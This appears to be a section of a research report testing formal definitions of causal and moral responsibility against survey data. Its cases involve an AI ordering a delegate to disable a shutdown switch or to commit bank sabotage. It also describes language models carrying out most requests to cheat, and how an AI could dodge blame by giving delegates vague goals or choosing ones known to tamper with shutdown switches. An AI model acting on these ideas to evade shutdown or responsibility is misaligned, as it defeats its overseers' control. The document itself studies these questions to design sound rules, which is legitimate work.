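### What the equations cannot tell apart

In the simplest chain, D = I and F = D, the AI gives an order and the delegate carries it out. Both acts are causes under the but-for test, all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, NESS, CNESS and Beckers's 2025 definition. Each act has degree of responsibility 1, and each party's Shapley share is 1/2. The instigator and the executor get the same result on every measure, but every group of participants above judged them differently in at least one version of the story.

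Direct NESS separates the instigator from the intermediary, but only by not counting the instigator as a cause at all, whereas participants gave Adam, the instigator, a rating of 75. The normality ranking grades the two causes equally because, under the updated definition, the world in which nobody gives the order and nobody disables the switch is a witness for both acts.

Beliefs can account for part of the gap. If an AI thinks that its delegate will obey with probability p, and nobody else threatens the switch, its degree of blame for giving the order is p. The delegate knows what it is about to do, so its degree of blame is 1. But participants rated the parties differently on causation as well as blame. In the low-agency version, they rated the user 20 points higher than the AI for causality, even though they thought the losses about equally likely without the user (24) and without the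 AI (22). Their causal ratings were evidently not just estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

Bonicalzi, Kulakova and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Responsibility Judgment*, contrast theories of causation based on dependence with theories based on the transmission of energy, as when one ball strikes another, and argue that both play a part in judgments of responsibility. The definitions in this report are all based on dependence. Transmission may also affect how people judge Ben and Adam, because only Ben physically strikes Veronica.

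*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) adds that the two parties have different things in mind. The person who carries out a decision has to work out where, when and how to do it, and knows what the act is meant to achieve, if not always why. An equation such as D = I leaves this out. A modeller could add variables for the delegate's planning, but each would be another link in the causal chain, and the definitions would still count the acts at both ends as causes.

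### Redundant acts and unusual ones

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts people's judgments better when several people contribute side by side. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the psychologists Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a game of counting triangles and then asked participants how responsible each player was for the result. The measure predicted the ratings more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or a model that scored players by how far their count was from the right number. Chockler claims a match with human judgment only "at a qualitative level", meaning that people's ratings rise and fall with the degree of responsibility but don't equal it.

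In these experiments the players contributed independently, and no player gave orders to another. The result therefore bears on the two simultaneous saboteurs and the nine delegates, but not on the chain from AI to delegate.

Carro and Lagnado cite earlier work in which people held each agent less responsible when several agents' acts overdetermined an outcome. This bears on the willing-delegate case, where the AI's redundant order has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. That value seemed too low beside verdict 1, but on this point the measure is closer to ordinary judgment than the verdict is. The tort principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because of another's is a legal choice, and people's ratings do not seem to follow it.

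Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking predicts that when an outcome needs two people's acts, people will hold the one who acted out of character more responsible, because undoing an unusual act leads to a more normal world than undoing a usual one. Kirfel and Lagnado's study, which Beckers cites in support of his own measure, found that when either act is enough, people instead hold the one who acted in character more responsible. The ranking does not predict this, because both acts then have the same witness, in which neither occurs, so it grades them equally.

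The finding about outcomes that need both acts matters for supervision because, in the restraint case, the failure needs both the delegate's attempt and the AI's inaction. If people judge inaction as they judge acts, an AI that usually restrains its delegates but lapses once will seem more responsible than one that never restrains them. Livengood raises the same worry about a neighbour known to be unreliable, and ordinary judgment may have the same defect here.

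### Backups, keys, neglect and foresight

The evidence on the other four verdicts is thinner.

None of these studies directly tests **Verdict 2**, that a waiting backup does not lessen the AI's responsibility. The work on redundancy concerns agents who all acted, and people may not judge an idle backup the same way.

Verdict 3 is that an AI that hands over a key nobody uses did not cause the failure but is still at fault. The claim about causation rests on theorists' intuitions. Halpern and Pearl wrote that "we would not want to say" the man who loads the unfired gun caused the death, and Beckers agrees, but neither reports asking anyone else. The claim about fault has some support. Cheung and colleagues cite findings that people blame others for bad intentions even when those others did not directly cause any harm.

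Under **Verdict 4**, a supervisor's inaction is a cause but a bystander's is not. Carro and Lagnado support the first half in their fourth study, which adds the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer skips security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated this omission about 82 for causality, against 73 for the AI that did the hacking, but the difference was not significant. No study included a bystander who could have stepped in but had no duty to, so the second half is untested.

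In the same version, the user also left the AI unsupervised, yet scored significantly lower than in the second study, where no developer appeared. The developer's neglect seems to have made people hold the user less responsible, while the AI's scores hardly changed. Under every definition in this report, however, adding a second negligent party to a conjunction does not change how much of a cause the first one is.

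Under Verdict 5, sabotage that nobody could foresee carries little blame. Earlier studies support the direction of this verdict, since they found that people give higher ratings for both blame and causation when an act is intentional and its result foreseeable. How much unforeseeability reduces blame is less certain. The user who innocently asked the AI for money still received a blame score of 45 to 50, although participants rated the losses as much less foreseeable to him than to the AI. Adam still scored 85 for blame when he asked Ben only to rough up Veronica. However, neither the user nor Adam took any care to prevent the harm. An AI that vets its delegate thoroughly and is then surprised might receive far less blame, but none of the stories describes such a party.

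Verdict 5 also makes foresight relevant to blame but not to causation. People do not separate the two this way, since a lack of intention lowered Adam's scores for both causal responsibility and blame.

The fourth study also bears on whose beliefs should count. In its other version, the developer ran the tests, learned that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants judged this developer about the same as the one who never tested. If they had gone by what each developer actually believed, they should have judged the one who knew of the danger more harshly. Their ratings fit the standard of reasonable belief better, although the two versions also differed in what the user had asked for.

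### What people do when they can delegate

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how people behaved, not how others judged them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each number they reported, so they could earn more by overstating a roll. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it for them.

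| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

More participants asked for cheating when they could do so less explicitly. A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same figures for those who delegated.

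The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans. Across this task and a second one about declaring taxable income, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models, all of them now several generations old, carried out about 60% to 95%. The most effective remedy was to end the instructions with an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating.

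These compliance rates can serve as p in the degree of blame. If nothing else would produce the cheating, a person who knows the rates has a degree of blame of 0.6 to 0.95 for ordering a machine to cheat and 0.25 to 0.4 for ordering a human. An order is more blameworthy when the delegate is more likely to obey, and the same holds for an AI that picks an obedient saboteur.

Delegating to machines can lead to better behaviour, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people who had money to share tended to choose the agents who would give away the least. Choosing an agent this way is another means of getting a result without ordering it, and an AI could do the same by choosing a delegate already known to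 tamper with shutdown switches.

### Whether a definition should match the ratings

There is a good case for requiring definitions of cause to match people's judgments. Authors usually test their definitions by checking whether the answers in examples sound right to them. Chockler attributes the usefulness of the Halpern–Pearl theory in computer science to "a good match between the results it produces and our intuition". If intuition is the evidence, the answers of 160 people should count for more than those of one author. Carro and Lagnado also point out that decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense, so a court may disagree with a developer whose rule clears an AI that most people would call the cause.

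One objection to basing a definition of cause on people's ratings is that the ratings depend on details that should not matter. An AI and a human who obeyed the same order scored 62 and 84, so a definition that reproduced these scores would need a variable for whether the party is human. An AI that disabled a switch on another's orders would then be less of a cause merely because it is an AI. The user's score fell when the story mentioned a negligent developer, and again when it described the AI as two programs instead of one. A definition that followed such ratings could let an AI reduce its responsibility by having its story told in more detail, which no sensible rule should allow.

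It is also unclear which ratings a definition should match. People judge those who act through others more leniently under conditions that favour intuition, but not under conditions that favour reflection. When Beckers and Halpern compare pairs of cases that differ in one respect, they reflect in much the same way as the participants who evaluated both cases together. Their intuitions may still be unrepresentative, but a survey of first reactions isn't enough reason to reject them.

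The discount would also cause a problem in a shutdown rule. The user who asked vaguely for money scored 51 for causality, compared with 82 for the user who ordered the crime. In the die-roll studies, the participants who could set a dial to profit and leave the rest to the machine cheated most. A rule that copied ordinary ratings would therefore be most lenient where delegation leads to the most cheating. An AI trained under such a rule would have reason to give its delegates vague goals and avoid asking what they planned to do about the shutdown switch.

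The answer depends on what the definition is for. Someone predicting how a jury or the public will react to a failed shutdown should use the ratings, including the lower score for an AI that followed orders. Someone writing a rule for the AI to follow should keep verdict 1 even where people's first reactions go against it, because the rule exists to remove the advantage of working through others. Verdict 1 is then a decision about how to treat delegation, so a survey could not refute it and could only show that people need the reasons explained to them.
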